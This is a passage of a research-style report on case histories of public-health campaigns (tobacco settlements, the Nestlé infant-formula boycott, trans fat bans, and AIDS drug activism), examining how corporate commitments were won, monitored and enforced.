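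The deal split the health groups. Matthew Myers of the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, who had taken part in the talks, favored bargaining because the alternatives seemed likely to achieve less. Smokers had been suing for forty years, and the companies had not yet paid damages to any of them. The industry was challenging the FDA's authority in court and might win. A law would protect children everywhere at once, while lawsuits could take decades and might produce only money. He thought a limit on damages was worth accepting if the deal saved enough lives.

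Opponents of immunity included Glantz, the group Americans for Nonsmokers' Rights, the former Surgeon General C. Everett Koop and the former FDA head David Kessler. They argued that lawsuits had produced the documents and made the companies negotiate, so advocates would be giving up their most effective tool just as it began to work. They also argued that Congress could regulate tobacco without granting immunity in return. Some objected that a few negotiators had no right to trade away the legal claims of sick smokers who had no part in the talks.

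In the models from the last section, firms are more willing to concede when they are guaranteed that their opponents will then leave them alone. Immunity would have given the tobacco companies that guarantee, but it would also have removed a penalty for breaking their word. Supporters thought FDA regulation and fines for missed targets would replace the threat of lawsuits, while opponents expected the industry to weaken both once it was safe from the courts.

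Senator John McCain turned the deal into a tougher bill in 1998. The companies withdrew their support in April and spent about $40 million on adverts against it. In May senators voted to remove the limits on liability, and in June the bill fell three votes short of the 60 it needed to proceed. The advocate Michael Pertschuk, a former head of the FTC, later argued in his book *Smoke in Their Eyes* that the movement had missed a historic opportunity. The Supreme Court ruled against the FDA in 2000, as Myers had feared. Congress did not give the agency authority over tobacco until 2009, but the industry never got its immunity.

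### The 1998 settlement

In November 1998, 46 states settled with the tobacco companies directly. The other four had already reached their own agreements. The American Museum of Tort Law's *’98 Tobacco Settlement* puts the expected payments at $206 billion over the first 25 years, and they continue for as long as the companies sell cigarettes. The states gave up their claims over smoking-related health costs, but individual smokers could still sue.

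Under the Master Settlement Agreement, the companies may not aim marketing at people under 18, use cartoons in adverts or put cigarette brands on clothing. They had 150 days to take down their billboards, and states could use any space still under lease for anti-smoking adverts at the company's expense. The companies also had to publish documents from the lawsuits and stop opposing eight kinds of state and local tobacco law.

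The settlement dissolved three industry bodies: the Tobacco Institute, the Center for Indoor Air Research and the Council for Tobacco Research, which had grown out of the Frank Statement's committee. According to a summary by the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, the settlement gave the FDA no authority, did nothing about second-hand smoke and set no limits on advertising inside shops. The companies more than doubled their marketing budgets over the next five years and spent most of the money on price discounts.

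The terms meet most of the criteria for a durable commitment. They are specific, state attorneys general can take violators to court, and the bans on billboards and cartoons remain in force 28 years later. The attorneys general have also used the ban on youth marketing to stop some magazine adverts.

The states had received more than $112 billion from the settlement by 2016, but it did not require them to spend any of the money on preventing smoking, and most have spent little on this. Payments fall when the companies' sales drop below their 1997 level, so the states lose income when people stop smoking.

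The payments may have done more good by making cigarettes more expensive. Richard Daynard, a law professor who chaired a project supporting lawsuits against the industry, says the payments forced the companies to raise prices. Lewit and colleagues had estimated from 1960s data that a 10% price rise would cut the number of teenage smokers by about 12%.

The companies also paid a new foundation $300 million a year for five years to educate the public about smoking. The foundation's "truth" campaign, which began in 2000, told teenagers how cigarette companies had deceived people. The settlement forbade adverts that "vilify" the industry, and Lorillard spent years trying to stop the campaign on those grounds before the Delaware Supreme Court ruled against the company in 2006.

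High school smoking fell by 18% between 2000 and 2002, according to the foundation's own survey, reported in Youth Today (2004), but prices were also rising. Matthew Farrelly and colleagues tried to separate the causes in the *American Journal of Public Health* in 2005 by comparing parts of the country where the adverts aired more and less often. Youth smoking fell from 25.3% to 18% between 1999 and 2002, and they attributed about 22% of that decline, or about 1.6 percentage points, to the campaign. One of the researchers was the foundation's president, and the areas that saw more adverts may have differed in other ways, but this is better evidence than the industry ever offered for its own youth programmes.

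### The racketeering judgment and the treaty

The US Justice Department sued the tobacco companies in 1999 under a law designed to fight organised crime. In June 2005, near the end of the trial, the department cut the amount it wanted them to spend on helping smokers quit from $130 billion to $10 billion. Six health groups, including the American Cancer Society and the Tobacco-Free Kids Action Fund, then won permission to join the case and argue for stronger remedies.

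In August 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler found that the companies had conspired for decades to deceive the public about the dangers of smoking. She banned terms such as "light" and "low tar" and ordered the companies to publish corrections. An earlier appeal ruling prevented her from ordering large payments. The companies fought over the wording of the corrections until 2017, when the first ones appeared in newspapers and on television. Shops displayed them on signs from 2023 until mid-2025. The health groups remained parties to the case throughout, so enforcement did not depend on the government's interest alone.

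Other countries relied more on a treaty, the World Health Organization's Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, which took effect in 2005. More than 180 parties have joined, though the United States has not. Article 5.3 requires governments to protect their tobacco policies from the industry's "commercial and other vested interests". Guidelines adopted in 2008 advise officials to meet companies only when regulation makes it necessary, to hold those meetings openly, and to refuse partnerships and voluntary codes. The guidelines reflect what the internal documents had revealed about the youth programmes, many of which the companies ran with governments.

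### How campaigners countered the industry

*Advocacy counterstrategies to tobacco industry interference in policymaking* (Matthes, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 30 studies of how campaigners responded to the industry's attempts to block or weaken tobacco policies. Ten covered the United States and 17 low- and middle-income countries.

| What campaigners did | Studies | Example |
|---|---|---|
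| Exposed the industry's conduct or false claims | 22 | Costa Rican advocates held a press conference about a health minister's private meeting with the industry |
| Approached decision-makers | 10 | Thai advocates lobbied the education ministry until it returned a Philip Morris donation |
| Produced or used evidence | 10 | Ukrainian advocates showed that cigarettes cost more in neighbouring countries, so a tax rise would reduce smuggling out of Ukraine |
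| Complained to officials or sued | 8 or 9 (the review's table and text differ) | Finnish advocates complained about the sponsorship of a yachtsman and won a conditional fine |
| Built coalitions | 8 | Colombian advocates ran workshops for tobacco sellers |
| Moved to another level of government | 1 | American advocates turned from state legislatures to towns |

The counts show how often researchers wrote about a tactic, not how well it worked. Few studies measured results, and fewer linked a campaigner's action directly to a change in policy. Complaints and lawsuits have some of the clearest successes, perhaps because a ruling is easy to observe, but some complaints got no reply and one court case took about three years. Many of the studies also described places where a policy had passed, and Matthes and colleagues suspect that successful campaigns were more likely to be written up.

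### What one country's history can prove

In the 1950s about 45% of American adults told pollsters that they had smoked in the past week. By 2024 about one in ten smoked. The economist Kenneth Warner estimated that the United States had 56 million smokers in 1985 and would have had 91 million without the anti-smoking activity that followed the 1964 Surgeon General's report. His estimate depends on many assumptions about how smoking would have spread, especially among women. It also includes the effects of news reports, science and taxes, so it cannot show how much the campaigns contributed.

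Some of the decline in smoking did not depend on campaigns. The share of American doctors who smoked fell from 60% in 1949 to 30% in 1964, as they read the research before the public did. Smoking in Britain has also dropped to roughly one adult in ten, without a Master Settlement Agreement or a racketeering judgment. This suggests that smoking in America could have fallen a long way without those legal victories, though they may still have helped.

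The historical evidence about motives is much stronger. The 1991 Philip Morris document is hard to explain unless the company saw its youth programmes as a way to prevent laws. People who accuse AI companies of copying tobacco's lobbying draw on this evidence, but it doesn't prove that AI companies have the same motives.

The 1998 settlement also shows how a specific promise can fail to cover a new product. It defines tobacco products as cigarettes and smokeless tobacco, which leaves out the liquid nicotine in most e-cigarettes. Juul, which began selling its e-cigarette in 2015, could therefore advertise in ways that cigarette companies could not. By 2019 more than a quarter of American high school students vaped. States had to sue again, and in 2022 Juul agreed to pay more than 30 of them nearly $440 million and to limit its marketing. Youth vaping has since fallen sharply.

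The American case is less useful for judging campaigns that negotiate with companies. The animal welfare group Mercy For Animals studied the history of tobacco campaigning from 1964 to 2000 for lessons it could use, and found that campaigners and companies had made little attempt to deal with each other directly before the 1998 settlement. Nearly everything campaigners won from the tobacco companies came through regulators, legislatures or courts.

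## Case histories: infant formula and trans fat

Campaigners against the marketing of infant formula bargained with companies, which tobacco campaigners seldom did. In 1984 they ended a seven-year boycott of Nestlé in return for a promise, and in 1988 they called for a new boycott because they believed the company was breaking that promise. Campaigners against artificial trans fat, an ingredient of many fried and baked foods, relied more on petitions and lawsuits. They began in 1994, and by 2018 the United States had almost entirely removed the ingredient from its food.

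### The Nestlé boycott

Parents mix formula powder with water, so a bottle made with dirty water can give a baby fatal diarrhoea. According to *Global infant formula*, the doctor Cicely Williams warned of the danger in a 1939 speech called "Milk and Murder". The problem grew in the 1960s, as sales fell in rich countries and manufacturers turned to poorer ones.

Nestlé had about 40% of the world market for infant formula. Critics accused it of giving hospitals free or cheap formula and of sending saleswomen dressed as nurses to new mothers. A free tin could create a lasting customer, because a mother who does not breastfeed in the first days may stop producing milk. In 1969 Nestlé told its investors that more women were giving birth in maternity hospitals, "where it is easier to reach mothers".

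In 1974 the British charity War on Want published a pamphlet called *The Baby Killer*. A Swiss group translated it under the title "Nestlé Kills Babies", and Nestlé sued. The company won after two years, but the judge fined the defendants only 300 francs and told Nestlé to change its publicity methods fundamentally. The case brought the campaign far more attention than the pamphlet had. On 4 July 1977 the American Infant Formula Action Coalition launched a boycott of all Nestlé products, which spread to Canada, Australia, New Zealand and Europe. Few of the people who joined were the mothers at risk, but they could take part by not buying Nestlé's chocolate and coffee.

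In 1979 the World Health Organization (WHO) and the UN children's agency, UNICEF, brought governments, companies and campaigners together to discuss the problem. Two years later the World Health Assembly, in which WHO's member states vote, adopted the International Code of Marketing of Breast-milk Substitutes by 118 votes to 1, with the United States voting against. Under the code, companies should not advertise formula to the public, give samples to mothers or offer gifts to health workers to promote it. The code is a recommendation, so it binds companies only where a country turns it into law, but companies are expected to comply even where no law exists.

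In 1982 Nestlé set up the Nestlé Infant Formula Audit Commission, chaired by the former US senator Edmund Muskie, to review complaints about its marketing. This was only partly third-party verification, because the members were outsiders with reputations to protect but Nestlé had created and funded the commission.

Nestlé agreed in 1984 to apply the code, and the campaigners ended the boycott. Most countries had no law requiring this, so legal pressure cannot explain the concession. *Mortality from Nestlé’s Marketing of Infant Formula in Low and Middle-Income Countries* (Anttila-Hughes, Fernald and colleagues, 2018) reports that the company had openly refused to meet the code's standards for several years. The boycott is the most likely cause of the change, although the code had also made it harder to refuse by giving the critics WHO's authority.

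The agreement had a weak point because the code let companies donate formula to hospitals for babies who could not be breastfed, but nobody had specified how many babies that was. Campaigners soon reported that companies were flooding maternity wards with free and cheap supplies, and in 1988 they called for a new boycott. The World Health Assembly later upheld their complaint about the supplies. The audit commission closed in 1991, but the second boycott is still going.

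In terms of the deadline test, the campaigners gave up their penalty before Nestlé had borne most of the cost of compliance. They later started a second boycott, so their threat was credible, but that boycott has not produced a similar agreement in 38 years. Nestlé's share of the formula market has fallen to about 22%, though this may be due more to competitors than to the boycott.

### How the monitoring network works

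Six of the groups at the 1979 meeting formed the International Baby Food Action Network (IBFAN), which now has more than 270 member groups in over 160 countries. Members collect adverts, labels, leaflets and free samples from shops, clinics and websites, and compare them with the code. A centre in Malaysia trains monitors, checks what they send in and publishes the violations by company. The companies have no control over the monitoring, and the network has continued it for more than forty years, long after most newspapers lost interest.

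Monitors look for violations where they expect to find them, so their reports show what companies do but not how often. Nestlé says that many of the allegations are out of date, lack proof or rest on IBFAN's own reading of the code. Some evidence from other bodies supports the monitors. In 1999 Britain's advertising watchdog ruled that Nestlé could not back up its claim to market formula "ethically and responsibly", after the campaign group Baby Milk Action supplied evidence against it. Anttila-Hughes and colleagues note that Nestlé's own compliance report listed 107 violations worldwide. In Laos in 2011, an auditor hired by Nestlé found rule-breaking promotional material in 4% of the shops it visited. Unlike the monitors' reports, such an audit can give a rate, but Nestlé chose the auditor, and a survey of shops gives little evidence about what happens in hospitals.

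Marketing has also changed since 1981. A study by WHO, UNICEF and the advertising agency M&C Saatchi found that company executives set up or joined mothers' groups on messaging apps (Taipei Times, 2022). Some health workers received commission on sales. In May 2025 the World Health Assembly passed a resolution on digital marketing. *Aggressive online baby formula campaigns must end* (2025), an opinion piece by a UN official, suggests that governments use AI to detect violations online.

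In September 2026 India's food regulator began legal action against Nestlé's Indian subsidiary. According to Claims Journal's *Nestle India Faces Legal Action Over Infant Formula Claims* (2026), the regulator objected to promotional material mentioning whey protein and "5 HMOs", a group of sugars, because Indian rules restrict such claims. Nestlé replied that the statements were factual and that an expert committee at the regulator had approved the labels. The regulator also found that a sample of a different Nestlé formula did not meet the standard for biotin, a vitamin. By October it had sent notices to Abbott as well (Mishra, 2026, *India regulator pulls up Nestlé, Abbott over infant-formula violations*).

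### What became of the code in national law

WHO and UNICEF's *Marketing of breast-milk substitutes* (2024) scores each country's laws out of 100 by how many of the code's provisions they contain. By March 2024, 146 countries had put at least part of the code into law. Only 33 scored 75 or more, the report's threshold for substantial alignment with the code. Another 40 were moderately aligned, 73 had some provisions and 48 had none. The Global Breastfeeding Collective's *Global Breastfeeding Scorecard, 2025* (2025) put the share of countries with substantially aligned laws at 17%, the same as a year earlier. Countries can also weaken their laws, as Ukraine did by repealing some of its earlier rules.

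Enforcement is the weakest part. Of the countries with laws, 59% name a body to do the monitoring but only 24% describe how it should work. About two-thirds set out penalties, but only 18% explain how officials should decide on and impose them. Only 34 countries completely ban gifts and incentives to health workers.

Mothers exclusively breastfeed 53% of babies under six months in countries whose laws spell out at least three of the provisions on monitoring and enforcement, compared with 27% in countries whose laws do not. The laws' effect may be smaller than this gap suggests, because the countries most closely aligned with the code, which are in Africa, the Middle East and South-East Asia, may already have had high breastfeeding rates. WHO's *Marketing of breast-milk substitutes* (2026) again reports that stronger laws go with more breastfeeding, but this correlation has the same problem.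 A better test would compare breastfeeding rates in the same countries before and after they change their laws.

These gaps affect Nestlé's promise too. The company says it follows the code "as implemented by national governments", so in a country with a weak law the promise may require little. Nestlé says it applies its own policy in poorer countries if that is stricter than national law, but the company writes that policy itself.

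### Estimating the harm

In 1978 the paediatrician Derrick Jelliffe told the US Senate that formula caused 10 million infant deaths a year. That cannot have been right, because it was close to the total number of infant deaths worldwide from all causes. Other estimates at the time were nearer to 1 million, but they came from simulations rather than comparisons of babies who had and hadn't been exposed to formula marketing.

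Anttila-Hughes and colleagues tried to make that comparison. They used surveys in which mothers list all their births and any children who died, covering 2.6 million births in 38 countries. They used Nestlé's annual reports to investors to find when the company began selling formula in 18 of the countries. They compared babies born to the same mother before and after Nestlé arrived, then compared that difference with the change between siblings over the same years in the other 20 countries. Comparing siblings removes the effect of family differences that stay the same over time, such as the mother's schooling.

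In families with unclean water, infant deaths rose by 19.4 per 1,000 births in the five years after Nestlé arrived, an increase of 27%. In families with clean water they rose by 3.6 per 1,000, which could easily be due to chance. Dirty water is therefore a more likely cause than the loss of breast milk alone. The estimated toll peaked at about 212,000 deaths in 1981.

They also checked whether 19.4 extra deaths per 1,000 births was medically plausible. They assumed that 63% of babies got formula, that Nestlé supplied 22% to 40% of it, that 56 babies in 1,000 died before their first birthday, and that diarrhoea caused 18.7% of those deaths. Earlier research had found that formula-fed babies were 10.5 times as likely to die of diarrhoea as breastfed ones. Multiplying these together gives 15 to 28, which is slightly too high because a risk 10.5 times as large adds only 9.5 times the original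 risk. Correcting for that gives about 14 to 25, which still includes 19.4.

The estimate has other problems. The surveys recorded each family's water supply at the time of the interview, which may have been different when the babies were born. Some other change that coincided with Nestlé's arrival could have hurt the poorest families most. An abstract of the 2018 version, reproduced in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, gave 9.4 deaths per 1,000 births in 46 countries, about half the figure in the 2025 revision. The study also measures the effect of the arrival of Nestlé's formula, not of its marketing methods. Some mothers would have bought formula without free samples or saleswomen in uniform, so the code could not have prevented all of these deaths even if every company had obeyed it.

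### Trans fat: labels and lawsuits

Manufacturers create trans fat when they bubble hydrogen through vegetable oil to make it more solid. The result, partially hydrogenated oil, is cheap and keeps well, but it raises harmful cholesterol and lowers the protective kind. Campaigners were partly responsible for its popularity. In the 1980s the Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI), an American consumer group, pressed fast-food chains to stop frying in beef fat, and many of them switched to partially hydrogenated oil. By the early 1990s research suggested that the oil was worse for the heart than the fat it had replaced.

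In 1994 the Center for Science in the Public Interest petitioned the FDA to require food labels to list trans fat. The agency proposed a rule in 1999 and issued the final version in 2003, which took effect in January 2006, twelve years after the petition.

Some companies acted before then. In September 2002 McDonald's promised to switch its American restaurants to an oil with about half as much trans fat by February 2003. It then postponed the change, and critics said it did not do enough to tell customers. Stephen Joseph, a lawyer who ran BanTransFats.com, sued. In 2005 McDonald's settled for $8.5 million, of which $7 million went to the American Heart Association and most of the rest paid for notices telling the public about the delay. It finished removing trans fat from its American fries in 2008. The promise had a date and a figure, so outsiders could tell that the company had missed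 it. But the settlement penalized McDonald's for not doing enough to tell customers about the delay, and did not set a new deadline.

Joseph had also sued Kraft in May 2003 to stop it selling Oreo biscuits to children in California. His case depended on the public not knowing about trans fat. The news coverage made that hard to argue, so he withdrew the suit within two weeks, saying that it had served its purpose. Kraft had taken trans fat out of Oreos by early 2006. It is unclear how much the lawsuit contributed, because Kraft had already begun work on reducing trans fat and would have had to print the amount on every packet from January 2006 anyway.

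Labelling seems to have changed what companies made as well as what shoppers chose. The FDA estimated that Americans ate 4.6 grams of trans fat a day in 2003 and about 1 gram in 2012. Removing the rest took a ban. CSPI had asked for one in 2004, but the FDA made no decision for nine years. In August 2013 Fred Kummerow, a 98-year-old scientist who had studied trans fat since the 1950s, sued the agency for ignoring his own petition. Three months later the FDA announced a preliminary finding that partially hydrogenated oils were not generally recognised as safe. It finalised the finding in 2015 and gave manufacturers until June 2018 to comply, with more time for some products.

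### Restaurant bans and heart attacks

New York City acted sooner. In 2005 its health department asked restaurants to stop using trans fat and advised them on how to do it. About half of them used it before this voluntary campaign, and about half still did a year later. The city then set a limit of half a gram per serving, which applied to frying oils and spreads from July 2007 and to all restaurant food from July 2008. By the end of 2008 fewer than 2% of restaurants were still using trans fat. This is an unusually clean comparison of a request with a rule, because the city, the restaurants and the ingredient were the same.

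Some other counties in New York State passed similar limits while others did not, which let Brandt and colleagues study the effect on health. *Systematic review of dietary trans-fat reduction interventions* describes their 2017 study, which compared hospital admissions from 2002 to 2013 in 11 counties with limits and 25 without. Both groups were highly urban. The researchers looked at whether admissions fell faster in the counties with limits, allowing for each county's existing trend. Comparing the two groups removes the effects of anything that affected every county equally, including the federal label.

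Three or more years after the limits began, admissions for heart attacks were 7.8% lower than the trends would have predicted, with a plausible range of 2.8% to 12.7%. Admissions for heart attacks and strokes together were 6.2% lower. Admissions for strokes alone were 3.6% lower, which might have been chance. The main doubt concerns New York City, which accounts for most of the people in the counties with limits. The city was also raising cigarette taxes and putting calorie counts on menus in those years, and the study cannot fully separate the effects of those policies from those of the trans fat limit.

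### The worldwide programme

In 2003 Denmark became the first country to limit trans fat to 2% of the fat in any food, according to *Global Surveillance of trans-Fatty Acids*. In 2018 WHO called on every country to follow. It recommends either the Danish limit or a ban on partially hydrogenated oils. At the time only 11 countries, with 6% of the world's people, had such a policy, according to Down To Earth's *World health assembly*. By May 2025 nearly 60 countries, with 46% of the world's people, had one, according to EnviroNews Nigeria's *Four countries recognised with life-saving trans fat elimination policies*.

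That is fast growth, but WHO has missed its targets. The first was to eliminate artificial trans fat by the end of 2023. The second was to have good policies by the end of 2025 in countries that account for at least 90% of the harm, and in mid-2025 progress was still well short of that. WHO estimated that policies in eight more countries would remove 90% of the deaths. UN News (2024) reported that the policies already in place could save about 183,000 lives a year, a projection from models of diet and disease.

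WHO also certifies countries that can show they enforce their rules. Resolve to Save Lives' *WHO awards countries for progress in eliminating industrially produced trans fats* (2024) names the first five as Denmark, Lithuania, Poland, Saudi Arabia and Thailand. Four more followed in 2025, and WHO took applications for another round until July 2026. So by 2025, only about one in seven countries with a recommended policy had proved that the policy was working.

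### Why one promise was easier to enforce

Two laboratories measuring the trans fat in a biscuit should get roughly the same answer, but formula marketing is harder to judge. India's regulator called the words "5 HMOs" promotion and Nestlé called them a fact, much as companies and campaigners in the 1980s disagreed about how much free formula a hospital needed. Evidence of a free sample or a commission may also disappear soon after a visit to a clinic, while a biscuit stays on the shelf for anyone to test.

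The companies' incentives also differ. A food manufacturer pays to find a new oil and change its recipe, and then gains little by changing back. A formula company that stops giving away samples loses potential customers every year. In the deadline test, its remaining cost never shrinks as the food manufacturer's does, so its promise needs monitoring for as long as it sells formula.

*Healthy people and healthy profits?* (Buse, Tanaka and Hawkes, 2017) describes two voluntary schemes that fit this pattern. In Britain, manufacturers agreed to put less salt in food, and average intake fell from 9.5 to 8.1 grams a day between 2001 and 2011. Public advice also contributed to the fall, which left intake well above the goal of 6 grams. In Canada, 17 companies pledged to advertise healthier food to children. An evaluation found that they ran more food promotions than companies outside the scheme,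 and that the products they promoted had more fat, sugar and salt.

Easy testing was not enough by itself to end the use of trans fat. New York's restaurants could have tested their oil in 2005, but half of them kept using trans fat until the city made them stop. Trans fat also had substitutes that customers barely noticed, and a single federal decision could cover the whole American market, whereas formula campaigners have had to pursue the same companies through more than a hundred legal systems. Cage-free egg pledges fall between the two cases, since inspectors can see whether hens are caged but the extra cost recurs with every dozen eggs.

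## Case histories: AIDS drugs and drug safety

The campaigns against tobacco, formula marketing and trans fat tried to restrict a product, but AIDS activists in the late 1980s wanted more drugs, sooner and at lower prices. They therefore needed the companies and officials they were attacking to succeed.

### ACT UP and the drug regulator

Activists in New York founded ACT UP, the AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power, in March 1987, the month the FDA approved AZT, the first drug against HIV. According to Epstein's *Impure Science* (1996), a history of AIDS research and activism, the New York chapter drew more than 150 people to its weekly meetings by the end of 1988. In those two years the chapter mainly targeted the FDA, which members blamed for keeping experimental drugs from dying people.

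On 11 October 1988 more than a thousand demonstrators surrounded the FDA's headquarters in Maryland, some of them lying down under mock tombstones, and police arrested about 200. The organisers had written a 35-page handbook on how the agency approved drugs and why that should change. Their press team reduced it to a few demands. Patients should get a drug as soon as early trials had shown it to be safe, trials should stop using placebos, people from every affected group should be able to join trials, and insurers should pay for experimental treatment. Two weeks later the activists met FDA officials and raised about five points, without theatrics.

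The FDA had begun to widen access before the protest. In July its commissioner had announced that patients could import small amounts of unapproved AIDS drugs for their own use. Conservatives who wanted less regulation of drug companies also put pressure on the agency, and became the activists' awkward allies. Consumer protection groups opposed them because they feared that weaker rules would let bad drugs through.

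### The price of AZT

AZT cost about $10,000 a year when it went on sale. Its maker, Burroughs Wellcome, cut the price by 20% in 1987 and attributed the cut to production savings. On 25 April 1989, four ACT UP members sealed themselves inside one of the company's offices with steel plates and demanded a further cut of at least 25%, according to Peace News' *Case study*. In August, a large trial found that AZT delayed AIDS in infected people who had no symptoms, so hundreds of thousands more Americans might take it. On 14 September, activists got into the New York Stock Exchange and stopped trading with a foghorn and a banner reading "Sell Wellcome". That month the company cut the price by another 20%, to $6,400 a year, according to POZ's *All in Good Time*.

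In a 1989 broadcast held by the American Archive of Public Broadcasting, a company representative questioned whether the protests had caused the cut. There is some reason for doubt, since the first cut was the same size and came before any of these protests, and a company whose market is about to grow tenfold can afford to charge less. But Burroughs Wellcome had kept its price unchanged after the trial results, while its shares rose by 40%, and it cut the price within weeks of the criticism peaking. One participant, in an interview published by the Paul Rudolph Institute, gives most of the credit to a wider coalition that pressed for congressional hearings and newspaper editorials, with the stock exchange protest as only the last push.

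A price cut is an easy concession to monitor, whatever its cause. Patients could see from their next bill whether the company had kept its word, so the deadline test hardly applied.

### How activists learned the science

Mark Harrington, a film scriptwriter who had studied German critical theory, stayed up one night listing every word he needed to understand about drug research. His list grew into a 50-page glossary for ACT UP members. Iris Long, a pharmaceutical chemist, taught newcomers. Brenda Lein in San Francisco read a foot-high stack of papers on one drug about ten times before it made sense. Epstein found that once activists could discuss the details, researchers felt bound by their professional norms to answer them.

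The most important argument was about access to experimental drugs outside trials. Researchers feared that if patients had it, nobody would join a trial. Martin Delaney, who ran the San Francisco group Project Inform, told a medical conference in 1988 that the restrictions were ruining the trials. Patients lied to get in, shared pills to reduce the risk of getting only a placebo, and dropped out if they discovered they were on one. If they had another way to get the drug, he argued, those who still volunteered would be more likely to follow the rules.

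Jim Eigo and other New York activists turned this into a proposal called the parallel track. Patients who could not join a trial would get the drug free while the trial went on. Anthony Fauci, who ran the government's AIDS research programme, adopted the idea in June 1989, saying there was no need "to hold a gun to their heads". Delaney may have exaggerated the cheating, since blood tests in the big AZT trial found little sign that patients were sharing drugs. But the researchers' fear also proved exaggerated. A trial of ddI, a drug similar to AZT, ran to completion even though the FDA approved ddI partway through.

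Activists also challenged the rules on who could take part in trials. At one New York site, researchers had screened 150 people for a ddI trial and found only three who were eligible, partly because the rules excluded people taking other medicines. David Byar, a government statistician, agreed that many such rules were unnecessary. Random assignment spreads differences between patients across the groups, so including patients on other drugs need not spoil the result. Another statistician, Susan Ellenberg, read ACT UP's research agenda at a conference in Montreal and invited activists to join her working group on trial methods.

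The influence went both ways. Eigo had opposed all placebos, but by 1991 he accepted them in short trials that could quickly answer an important question.

### Why the Treatment Action Group left ACT UP

Activists next wanted a say in which drugs the government tested. Committees of the AIDS Clinical Trials Group, a publicly funded research network, made those decisions, and the network's leading scientists tended to vote for their own kind of study. In May 1990 a thousand people protested at the National Institutes of Health, and police arrested 82. Harrington recalled that his fellow activist Peter Staley had suggested having dinner with Fauci beforehand to warn him. Fauci later overrode the researchers' objections, opened the meetings and gave each of 22 community representatives a seat on a committee.

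By then the movement was dividing. Epstein describes several causes, which made each other worse:

- The people who knew the science best were mostly white men with good educations, and other members found it hard to catch up. At one New York meeting in 1990, a small core traded acronyms while 20 or 30 others sat silently at the back.
- Many of the men with HIV wanted new drugs above all. Many women and members of colour also wanted to change a health system that excluded them. Trials often barred women who could become pregnant, and the official definition of AIDS left out illnesses that only women got, which cost them disability benefits.
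- Harrington's circle met officials routinely, while the women's caucus had to stage a sit-in to get a meeting.

Members of a women's committee proposed a six-month halt to meetings with government officials. Harrington was astonished that anyone would give up seats the group had spent years demanding. His opponents thought access had gone to a few people who no longer answered to the rest of the group.

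Harrington and his colleagues left ACT UP to form the Treatment Action Group (TAG) on 22 January 1992, according to the group's chronology. TAG was smaller and more exclusive than ACT UP, which one founder described as 900 people in a room trying to run a democracy.

The negotiators also protested. Five days later, eight TAG members chained themselves to trucks at the drug company Astra over the price of a medicine for an eye infection. Women activists who stayed outside the committees eventually got the definition of AIDS changed. But the split did harm. According to Schneps Media, the novelist and historian Sarah Schulman sees it as a sign of ACT UP's declining vitality. The negotiators had got their seats partly because officials believed they could bring out large protests, and after 1992 they had weaker ties to the people who would have joined those protests.

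### South Africa and the 39 companies

In 1997 South Africa passed a law to make medicines cheaper, partly by allowing imports from countries where the same drug cost less. Drug companies sued to overturn it, arguing that it infringed their patents. The Treatment Action Campaign (TAC), which Zackie Achmat and other activists founded in December 1998, asked to join the case as a friend of the court, an outsider who may submit arguments and evidence. According to The Pharma Letter, the judge agreed and postponed the hearing for six weeks so that the companies could reply.

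On 19 April 2001, the day after the hearing resumed, all 39 companies dropped the case and agreed to pay the other side's costs. Walgate's *AIDS drugs manufacturers drop case* suggests that the turning point may have been evidence that the companies could not justify their prices. Doctors Without Borders' *Drug Companies in South Africa Capitulate Under Barrage of Public Pressure* (2001) credits worldwide condemnation. Both explanations could be true, because defending the prices in open court would have brought more condemnation.

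The largest price cuts came before the drug companies dropped their lawsuit against South Africa, so the withdrawal cannot have caused them. *Drug Makers Drop South Africa Suit Over AIDS Medicine*, a news report reposted by Global Action on Aging, cites WHO officials as saying that the yearly cost of treating one patient in Africa had fallen over two years from $10,000 to $1,000 for patented drugs and $600 for generic copies. Competition better explains the fall. Indian manufacturers could legally copy the drugs because India did not then grant patents on medicines themselves, and in February 2001 one of them, Cipla, offered Doctors Without Borders a three-drug combination for $350 a year. The court victory protected a law that could help South Africa buy drugs at lower prices.

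The victory did not get drugs to patients. CorpWatch's *South Africa* reported that the government said it had no plans to buy generic AIDS drugs. According to i-Base, the health minister called the drugs too expensive, too dangerous and too difficult to manage. TAC, which had just helped the government in court, then sued it. In 2002 the Constitutional Court ordered the government to make available in public hospitals a drug that helps prevent mothers from passing HIV to their babies. Public treatment for adults began only in 2004.

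The lawsuit also had effects abroad, which according to Doctors Without Borders (MSF, 2002) included the declaration on patents and public health that World Trade Organization members adopted in November 2001.

### Bedaquiline

Campaigners used similar methods against Johnson & Johnson over bedaquiline, a drug for tuberculosis that resists older medicines. In 2012 a six-month course cost $900 in poor countries, $3,000 in middle-income countries and $30,000 in rich ones. Make Medicines Affordable reports that the price for poorer countries fell to $400 in 2018, after a deal with South Africa, and to $272 in 2020.

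The main patent was due to expire in July 2023, but the company had applied for further patents on variations of the drug, which would keep generic makers out for longer. Critics call this evergreening. A case study by the South Centre (2026), an organisation of developing countries, describes how civil society groups in several countries argued that the later patents contained no real invention. India lets outsiders oppose a patent before it is granted, and two women who had survived drug-resistant tuberculosis opposed one of the company's applications. The Indian patent office rejected it in March 2023.

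The company then conceded in stages. In July 2023 it licensed the Global Drug Facility, which buys tuberculosis drugs for many countries, to supply generic versions. A month later it offered the facility its own version at $130 a course, according to CIDRAP's *J&J agrees to lower price of TB drug bedaquiline*. South Africa, which bought the drug separately, was still paying $306, and its competition authority opened an investigation in September. At the end of that month Johnson & Johnson promised not to enforce its later patents in 134 low- and middle-income countries, up from 44 under its earlier deal (both figures from TBfighters' *Johnson & Johnson Commit to Non-Enforcement of Secondary Patents*, 2023). In July 2024 South Africa dropped its inquiry after the company cut its price there by more than 40% and withdrew a patent.

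No single campaign deserves full credit. The patent rejection in India, the end of the main patent, online protests and the South African inquiry all came within seven months, and each reduced what the company would lose by giving in. The promise looks durable because Johnson & Johnson would have to sue a generic manufacturer to break it, which would attract public attention.

### Accelerated approval and the missing trials

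ACT UP's demand for faster approval led to a lasting rule change in 1992, when the FDA created accelerated approval. This lets a company sell a drug for a serious illness once trials show an improvement in a surrogate marker, a measurement that is reasonably likely to predict longer or better life. For AIDS drugs, the marker was the number of CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys. The company must then keep a new kind of corporate promise by running a confirmatory trial to find out whether patients benefit.

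The early results were mixed. The FDA approved ddI in 1991 based on CD4 counts, and the final trial results supported that decision. In 1992 it approved ddC for use with AZT because patients on both drugs had more CD4 cells. A year later, a larger trial found that 39% of patients on the combination had become seriously ill or died, compared with 42% on AZT alone and 43% on ddC alone. The difference could easily be due to chance, but ddC stayed on sale.

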